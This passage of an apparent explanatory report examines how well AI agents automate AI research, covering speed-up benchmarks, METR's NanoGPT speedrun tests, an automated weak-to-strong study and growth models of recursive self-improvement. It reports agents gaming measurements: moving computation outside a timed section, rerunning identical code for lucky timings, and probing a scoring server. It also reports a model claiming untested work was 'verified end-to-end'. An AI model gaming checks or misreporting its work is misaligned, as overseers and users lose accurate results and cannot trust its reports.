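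On the training test, Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×, and calls Claude superhuman at this kind of work. That seems fair for a single working day, but Anthropic gives no result for people who worked longer. On a similar test, in which models speed up a kernel, Anthropic equates 4× with one hour of human effort, 200× with eight hours and 300× with forty. A very large multiple can therefore represent only a few days of work. Anthropic has not published equivalents above 4× for the training test, so it is not known how many hours of human work would match 52×.

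The numbers also depended on the hardware. In June 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that earlier tests had run on whichever type of processor happened to be available, which affected the timings. It repeated the test on a single type, with roughly 30 attempts per model:

| Model | Average speed-up in the repeat |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.0× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× |
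| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.8× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6× |

The trend remains after the correction. Mythos Preview's score is about 15 times Opus 4's in the repeat, compared with 17 times in the original results. Opus 4.8 did worse than the model before it, Opus 4.7, which scored 50.7×. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. The test therefore partly measures how long a model keeps trying.

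Mythos Preview also found a way to cheat. The program called one function outside the timed section, so the model moved all the real computation into that function, and the timed section only looked up the result. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the average.

As Anthropic warns, a 52-fold speed-up on this program does not mean that Claude could make a frontier training run 52 times faster, because the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A program that a person can make four times faster within a day has not been heavily optimized. Frontier training code leaves much less room, as AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini suggests. A frontier run also uses thousands of chips that have to exchange data, a problem that hardly arises in a small program.

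The size of the number is another reason for doubt. If algorithmic efficiency normally grows threefold a year, a 52-fold gain would equal about three and a half years of progress. A jump of that size is inconsistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic no longer uses these scores to decide whether a model could automate the company's research. Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's thresholds for top human performance on almost every task in the series, but staff who worked with it every day found that it was not close to replacing them.

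### Code that people have already optimised

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) tests agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where the code has much less room for improvement. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

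METR tried to find an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget above which a person would do better than the agent for the same money. It first had to estimate how much human progress costs. Two prolific contestants estimated that six of their records, which together made a 9.8% improvement, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and scaled those estimates up because they were too low for the records METR could check. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

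METR then had six models try to beat the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on computing over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the programs again. Training times vary a little by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest tends to pick one that had a lucky run. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions. If all of them were equally fast, the best single timing would typically be about three standard deviations faster than the average.

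Agents sometimes do this knowingly. In a separate optimisation session at Anthropic, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. One of its notes reads "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement".

The two newest models that METR tested made real but small improvements. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. Opus 4.8 averaged 32.6× on Anthropic's training program. The two tests differ in hardware and budget, but the main reason for the gap between Opus 4.8's results must be that the NanoGPT contestants had already found most of the easy improvements.

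The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by studying its own training logs. He would have rejected other changes as brittle, such as freezing part of the model once it had almost reached the target. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Most of the changes would not help much with other models.

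More spending is unlikely to fix this soon. The newer models' gains rose roughly with the logarithm of the money spent, so each doubling of the budget added about as much as the one before. If a doubling adds a quarter of a percentage point, raising the budget from $5,000 to $10,000 buys gains at $20,000 per 1%, eight times METR's price for human work. Raising it from $10,000 to $20,000 buys them at $40,000 per 1%. METR was surprised that the price of human progress stayed almost flat as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half.

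The horizons are uncertain. If people need $10,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if they need $1,000, it falls to $120. The human cost also excludes GPU time, whereas experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' costs. METR thinks a better set-up would make the agents cheaper without adding much to their final gain. Its test did not cover people and agents working together, which could be much more productive than either alone.

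### Inventing a training method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents come up with methods for a problem that researchers had not solved. They studied how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

The weak model in the main test labelled pairs of chat replies according to which one people would prefer, and made many mistakes. The strong model then had to learn the task without seeing any correct labels. If w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels, and s is the accuracy it reaches with the method under test, then

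share of the gap recovered = (s − w) / (c − w).

Suppose w is 60% and c is 80%. A method that recovers 23% of the gap brings the strong model to 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% brings it to 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing findings, recovered 97% in five days. The agents used 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 in computing and model use. If the two people worked eight hours a day, their labour would have cost about $17,000 at METR's hourly rate, so the agents did far better on a similar budget. The comparison would be fairer if the people had also tried to invent something instead of adjusting existing methods, since the agents were free to combine methods and invent new ones.

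One of the agents' methods has the strong model label each pair and estimates how reliable the weak model is on pairs of that sort. Where the weak model looks unreliable, the method relies more on the strong model's label. It then trains on the combined labels, uses the result to improve its estimates, and repeats. It recovered 78% of the gap. Other methods were stranger, and some worked in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

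People contributed more than the starting signal. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, explains that the team chose a problem with a single objective score, which most safety problems lack. The team also built the datasets and the scoring server, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had, but far less than 97%. Telling the agents which steps to follow made their results worse. When they chose their own steps, they ran a small test of an idea before a full experiment.

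The agents also exploited the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For questions with two possible answers, an agent could find the correct one by changing its answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. On a mathematics dataset, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. The team disqualified the entries it caught.

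Because the agents could submit an unlimited number of times, even a method found without cheating might have been fitted to the test data. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the two best methods on new kinds of task. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics but made performance worse in coding.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had recovered 78%. They tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's opinions, so a better version might have worked. Still, they think the agents' methods tend to depend on peculiarities of the models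 and data used to develop them.

Agents have since had more success on a large model when they could experiment on it directly. In a study by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to correct bad behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Its solution needed just over 2,000 training examples. Most of the agents' methods were improved versions of techniques already favoured in the literature, so this is better evidence of skilled development than of new ideas.

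### Choosing the next step

In both studies, people had already decided what to work on. Choosing well is a large part of research taste, and taste is harder to test because nobody knows how the options not taken would have turned out.

Anthropic tried to get around this with records of real research sessions from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher chose the better next step. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

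The test includes only moments when Anthropic's researchers chose badly, so it does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

The two results together give a rough idea of how the model would do across a whole session. If researchers choose badly in a share q of all moments, the model's overall rate of winning is

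0.64q + 0.20(1 − q),

which is above one half only if q is more than about 0.68. The model would be the better guide overall only if researchers went wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The true figure could be different, since the 20% covers several models and many ordinary moments probably belong in neither set.

The comparison between models is more useful, because they were all tested on the same 129 moments. With so few moments, chance could shift either score by about 8 points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real but its size is uncertain. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, and a judge that has seen how a session ended may favor a suggestion that resembles the eventual solution, even if there was little reason to choose it at the time.

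### Whole research projects

A complete project includes hundreds of such choices, and researchers usually judge the result by peer review. In 2025, one of three papers written by the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that this is weak evidence. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, ten submissions would produce at least one acceptance about 65% of the time.

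Kirgis and colleagues instead gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agents' work. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, GPUs and full web access for each question.

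The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, with human help only for logistics such as credentials and one software bug. This surprised the team, since 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The two papers were poor, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and both reviewers were confident in their verdicts. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own first ideas, then dropped them after small tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Because the agents began with their most ambitious ideas, giving up early left them with the weakest ones.

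A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. If each experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that tests three good ideas once each will reject all three about a third of the time. One agent tested a few signals inside a model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

In the agents' self-reviews, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither changed its basic approach after the first ten hours. Both stopped with well over half of their model budget unspent.

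The agents in the weak-to-strong study also began with tests that needed few resources, and this helped them. The reason may be that each agent had a trustworthy score and eight other agents exploring other directions. Wrongly rejecting an idea did little harm, because another agent could return to it and see from the score that it worked. An agent working alone on an open question has no such signal, so it has to judge for itself how much a failed experiment proves.

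Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to another approach. To test whether the software around the model had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex, and found nearly all the same ones. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

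METR saw a similar weakness when it tested Mythos 5 before release. According to Anthropic, which published METR's findings, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success and which information to focus on. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

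### Developers with and without AI

An agent that fails at a task alone may still help a person a great deal. METR measured this help in a 2025 randomised trial in which experienced software developers worked with and without the AI tools of the time. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work, reports that the tools slowed the developers down by 19%.

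That result is out of date because models have improved greatly since early 2025. It is still a useful warning that a model can look impressive on its own and yet slow a skilled person down, for example if checking its work takes longer than doing the job.

In METR's later survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median estimate was instead a gain from AI of between 1.4 and 2 times. Like Anthropic's staff polls, the survey relies on people's own estimates. METR considers a new trial among researchers the ideal test, but says that an accurate one is very difficult to run. One likely obstacle is that people who now depend on AI may refuse to work without it, and those who agree may not be typical.

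### What a check costs

The agents did best where they could test ideas quickly and cheaply. A NanoGPT training run takes less than two minutes, and each run in the weak-to-strong study took less than two hours. By contrast, an expert review of a research paper can take days. METR points out that the effect of a new training algorithm on a frontier model may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on computing.

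The value of research taste depends largely on how much it costs to test an idea. Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's ideas works, and one in twenty of a good researcher's. If a test costs $5, the agent will spend about $5,000 for each success and the researcher about $100, and a laboratory may not mind the difference. If a test costs $1 million, those figures rise to about $1 billion and $20 million. Anthropic suggests that producing many ideas might make up for a lack of taste, but this is plausible only when tests are cheap.

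Laboratories can reduce the cost by testing ideas on small models first. But the method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4 had worked well on a small model, so someone still has to judge which results from small models will hold for larger ones.

When no automatic check exists, a model's own account of its work is a poor substitute. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 and found 41 cases where the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 where it reported work as finished or tested when it wasn't. In one of these, the model told a user that a change was "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the change failed as soon as the user tried it.

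The NanoGPT results show that being able to check work easily does not guarantee progress. The tests also differ in length and difficulty, and developers can train models much more easily on tasks with a verifier, so the effort of checking may not be the only reason for the pattern.

How much these results matter for the pace of AI depends on how much frontier development work takes few resources to check. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Anthropic argues that ideas which change the whole field come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. METR expects that improvements to the later stages of training, and to the running of finished models, will often take few resources to verify, while changes to pretraining will rely more on small-scale tests. If so, AI could speed up some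 parts of model development long before it can choose a laboratory's research direction. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI could also become much better at optimising AI systems without improving as much at other valuable work.

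## Growth models of when feedback becomes acceleration

Anthropic's models seem to be improving faster, partly because AI helps develop them, but the company has also kept adding staff and chips. Nobody can observe what would happen if it stopped adding them, so researchers use mathematical models to estimate it. Most of these mathematical models adapt a standard economic theory of growth, in which research produces new ideas but ideas become harder to find.

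These models describe each link in the feedback loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and other inputs stay the same. If a laboratory hires 1% more researchers and makes discoveries 0.5% faster, the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers is 0.5. If that elasticity stays constant, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Elasticities multiply along a chain of links, so if 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises research effort by 0.3%, then 1% more efficiency raises research effort by 0.6%.

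### The loop and its threshold

In the model Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026, better algorithms, as measured by algorithmic efficiency, make AI systems more capable. More capable systems add to research effort, which also includes human work and compute for experiments. More research effort leads to better algorithms.

Progress accelerates if the growth rate of efficiency rises as efficiency itself rises. When efficiency is 1% higher, discoveries must therefore add to it more than 1% faster, since otherwise the additions would shrink in proportion to what already exists. Let p be the elasticity of discovery with respect to research effort, e the response of research effort to capability, and c the response of capability to efficiency. Past progress also affects discovery directly, with elasticity q, because it uses up the easiest ideas and provides tools for finding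 others. The condition is

q + p × e × c > 1.

Subtracting q from both sides and dividing by 1 − q gives

[p / (1 − q)] × e × c > 1.

The part in brackets is the return to research, which allows for ideas getting harder to find. The condition is therefore that the product of the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency is greater than 1. The division is valid only if q is below 1, as it seems to be in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

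The total on the left of the first inequality determines how growth behaves when outside inputs stay fixed. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Total response | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Exponential |
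| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | Accelerating |

In the last case, all the later doublings would fit within about eight years of the start. No real process could continue that way, and the response would change long before then.

### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimated each part of the loop to find out which case applies today. They calculated the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. For efficiency, they used the finding by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that pretraining efficiency roughly triples each year. The research inputs, staff and computing power, have also grown about threefold a year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

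They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, doubling the training compute raised the score by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to 6.5 in the formula because 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5. They assumed that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. The condition then becomes

1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e > 0.15.

Progress would therefore be self-sustaining if each extra point on the index led to at least 15% more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have needed to get about 15% more research done just by switching models.

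The researchers had almost no direct evidence on this response, so they made a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In the poll about Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4×, which the company thought was too high. A 4× uplift spread over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point. This is below 15%, so the feedback was not strong enough.

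The whole product is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56. With feedback of that strength, AI could double the pace of progress without making progress self-sustaining. If staff and experimental compute keep growing at a steady rate while training compute stays fixed, efficiency in this model would eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as without feedback. The reason is the same as for the optimising compiler, whose gains added up to more than the first one.

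### How easily the result changes

The 0.56 depends heavily on two uncertain values, and the table varies both. The table's figures are not in the paper, but they use the same formula and keep research inputs growing threefold a year.

| Uplift over 16 points | Efficiency grows 2.5× a year | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
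| 2× | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

An uplift of 2× is only about 4% per point, far below the threshold. But if efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one 2026 estimate for the whole process of building a model suggests, the return to research rises to ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The 9% estimate would then be high enough for feedback to become acceleration.

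This does not show that AI progress has become self-sustaining. The only product above 1 combines the highest estimate of efficiency growth with an uplift that is probably exaggerated. It also assumes that research effort rises as much as each person's output, although research also needs compute. If people's work accounts for half of research effort, a true uplift of 4× multiplies total effort by about 4^0.5, or 2, which gives a product of 0.59 even with tenfold efficiency growth.

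The higher growth rate also has to be compared with the research inputs that produced it. If efficiency grows faster because companies put more into research, the return to research has not risen as much as it seems. With tenfold growth and a 4× uplift, the product falls back to 1 if inputs grew about 3.7-fold a year instead of threefold. Inputs could easily have grown that fast, because the calibration leaves out growth in the compute that AI systems use to do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

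The feedback could also be stronger than 0.56, because an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. If half of the uplift, from 2× to 4×, came with the last four points, the recent response would be ln 2 / 4, or about 17% per point, which is above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising because better models are useful for more of the work.

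On the other hand, the staff's 4× figure is for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the response per point was smaller than 9%. The 12× uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026 has the same problem. An uplift of 12× over 16 points would just reach the original threshold, but the staff were using a newer internal model that is probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

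Spending offers another way to estimate the response. If a company divides its budget well, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research, and an input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. Studies of much older models imply that one index point has the same effect as running 15–30% more copies of an AI system. Even at 30%, a response of 0.15 would require AI systems' own running costs to make up about half of all research spending. At 15%, those costs would have to slightly exceed total research spending, which is impossible. No company has published the actual share.

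In a note for METR, two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain part of the model is how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Growth spurts

Even if the product exceeds 1, it may not stay above 1. AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others, and those parts can improve faster until something else limits overall progress.

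Suppose a training run needs 100 units of compute, split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling that process's efficiency cuts the total to 75 units. Two more doublings cut it to 62.5 and then 56.25. Overall efficiency rises by 33%, then 20%, then 11%, and it can at most double, because the other process still needs 50 units. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress may briefly accelerate while AI improves the first process, then slow down as the second takes up a larger share of the compute.

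A spurt can also end because a component is close to its limit. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Even a perfect version of the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved would have cut Gemini's training time by only about 5%. Other parts of model development have more room to improve. Some algorithms have already become several orders of magnitude more efficient and may do so again.

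Spurts can follow one another if AI learns to ease each new bottleneck, so six months of accelerating efficiency growth is not enough alone to show whether the acceleration will last. The gains are more likely to run out if they came mostly from faster kernels and more efficient ways to run finished models than if AI had also improved how models are designed and what they are trained on.

### Narrow and broad capability

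The loop requires AI systems that are good at improving AI, but they need not be good at running a company, treating patients or settling legal disputes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which feeds back into algorithms, from broad capability, which affects the rest of the economy. Narrow capability could accelerate by itself, perhaps along with capability in other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming.

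For broad capability to accelerate too, it must keep benefiting from better algorithms. Suppose the total response of discovery to efficiency is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. Suppose also that the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency falls by 0.3% for every 1% gain in efficiency, perhaps because companies lack data on how real organisations work. The sum is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1 for acceleration, so growth in broad capability would slow even while the company's algorithms improved faster and faster.

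Conversely, a system that only optimises benchmarks might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every domain. Separating the two kinds of capability lets researchers ask how much of the improvement carries over, which an average across coding and mathematics benchmarks cannot show.

### The work that AI cannot do

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all, from its efficiency, the amount of research it gets done per unit of compute on those tasks. The main result is that progress can sustain its own acceleration only if both improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other.

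If AI could perform only half of research tasks, people would still have to do the other half, however cheap AI became. If research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law applies and unlimited AI labour can at most double research output. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, as Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about sixfold. If AI can perform 90% of tasks, these limits rise to 10-fold and about 370-fold.

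If AI could perform more tasks but never became more efficient, the number of chips would limit how much research it could do. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. Learning new tasks lets the AI systems do more kinds of work but not more work in total, so the company can never do more research than 2,000 researchers could.

For efficiency, Tadepalli combined estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. They suggest that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grows 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, and any ratio above 1 meets the condition. For capability, he used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work it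 could not do before. After removing the part of the growth that came from extra compute, he got a ratio of 3.45.

He then drew each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose and data from past AI development. The rate of efficiency growth contributed more to the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. Both conditions held in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

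The ratio of 1.07 does not contradict the 0.56 from the other calibration because the two measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model adds to research now, when people and experiments still account for most of the effort. Tadepalli asks whether growth would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over tasks at its recent pace. Feedback could be too weak to accelerate growth today but become strong enough later.

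The capability estimate of 3.45 is less secure than it looks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for a long project and failed at judging which results to trust, a different kind of difficulty from length. Toby Ord, at Oxford University's AI governance initiative, argues that the time horizon resembles a mean time between failures. It could in theory rise to infinity for a system that was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test but still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

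### Whether compute limits research

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

The severity of the problem depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments. Careful researchers can choose better experiments, get more out of each result or work with smaller models. If these substitutes are good enough, AI labour can keep speeding up progress with a fixed number of chips. If research needs thinking and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, adding AI researchers soon stops helping.

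Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate that a 1% fall in the relative price of compute led to about 2.6% more compute per employee. The 2.6 is the elasticity of substitution, and a value above 1 means that compute and labour can replace each other well enough for AI labour to avoid the bottleneck.

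They then repeated the analysis assuming that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest current models. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than compute became cheaper, but the companies kept running them. This gives an estimated elasticity of substitution of about −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, labour and experiments would have to grow together, and even an unlimited number of AI researchers could raise progress only up to a fixed limit. Acceleration would then require new ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

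The two estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The second is especially fragile because Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of its training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, which is the quantity the second version is supposed to study. They acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong.

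In the case between these two, labour and compute each keep a constant share of the research effort. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), giving compute a weight of about two-thirds cuts the effective return to research roughly threefold, to below 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's estimates of the return, which Tadepalli compares with his own, range from 1 to 4 and assume that AI has fully automated research. A threefold cut would lower that range to about 0.3–1.3, mostly below the threshold of 1.

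One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a company can train a model of last year's quality with a third of the compute, it can run three times as many experiments on models of that quality. This helps if the findings carry over to the best new models, but much less if the company uses the same improvement to train a better model and then has to experiment at that model's scale. Companies could settle part of this dispute by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and comparing their progress, but large experiments like this would be expensive.

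Compute may also limit how much a new algorithm helps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter level. The transformer's advantage was thus greater in larger training runs, and some of what looks like algorithmic progress would not have appeared if compute had stayed at its old level.

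Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which algorithms help only up to a level set by the available compute. With compute fixed at 100, raising the quality of the algorithms from 10 to 100 makes models ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect. Automated research could then discover excellent algorithms without improving models, because nobody would have enough chips to use them.

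They also offer a less pessimistic explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected larger runs to come. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that do more with the same chips. The historical pattern does not prove that progress with fixed compute is impossible, but it weakens forecasts that treat past efficiency gains as independent of scale.

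In practice, compute will not stay fixed. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips, creating another feedback loop. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not, but it would probably be slower than software feedback because companies have to build chip factories, data centres and power supplies. The total supply of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year.

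### How long each cycle takes

Growth equations usually treat feedback as continuous, as if each improvement immediately helped produce the next. Ord argues that this makes the most extreme outcomes look easier to reach than they are. An improvement has to go through design, testing and often a new training run before it can contribute to another. He calls the time for one cycle of this feedback the generation time.

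In some continuous models, capability reaches infinity on a definite date, though few people take this literally. Ord shows that this cannot happen if the time per generation stays above some minimum. Suppose each generation takes six months and squares a system's capability score. A score of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This growth is much faster than exponential, but the score stays finite because only a finite number of generations fit into any period.

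For growth to reach infinity by a certain date, the cycles of improvement would have to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit in before it. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on take two years in total. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also become arbitrarily short, but their total length grows without limit. The size of the improvement in each cycle matters little, as long as the sum of the improvements has no upper bound.

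Actual generation times range from seconds for an agent rewriting the software around a model, to months for better pretraining, and sometimes decades for new chipmaking technology. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system better, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same.

Ord thinks a plausible explosion would start at today's roughly exponential rate of progress and accelerate as cycles became shorter. Once the cycles could not get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off near some limit. The middle of this process could still be extremely disruptive. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of ordinary progress every year.

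His argument also implies that the calibrations can't establish whether growth will eventually explode, because that depends on the whole future path of the feedback, including how short the cycles can get. A measurement above 1 over a few months is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into a test that resembles Yudkowsky's reactor. He defines a recursive reproduction number,

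R = (χ × a) / σ,

where a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing and training to reach the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75, and the effects of a small improvement die away over successive cycles. If the company removes bottlenecks and raises χ to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and the effects grow.

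In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing R. Progress can therefore be fast even when R is below 1, and a system with R slightly above 1 may look ordinary at first. The delay before an improvement leads to better research also limits growth. If the delay is six months and R is 1.5, the improvement's effects can grow by at most 50% every six months, however much work the company does in between.

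Laboratories also learn from each other, so measuring R at one laboratory may not be enough. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.6, and each gains another 0.6 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but their joint number is 1.2. Burtsev has no direct measurements of a, χ or σ at real laboratories, and he presents his simulated timelines as illustrations of the mechanism, not as forecasts.

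### What the models assume about a new algorithm

All these calibrations use data from the present approach to AI: the efficiency of past language models, the growth of the companies that build them, and benchmarks on which those models have been improving. Higher or lower values would change the forecast for this approach, but would not show whether a different algorithm could overtake it.

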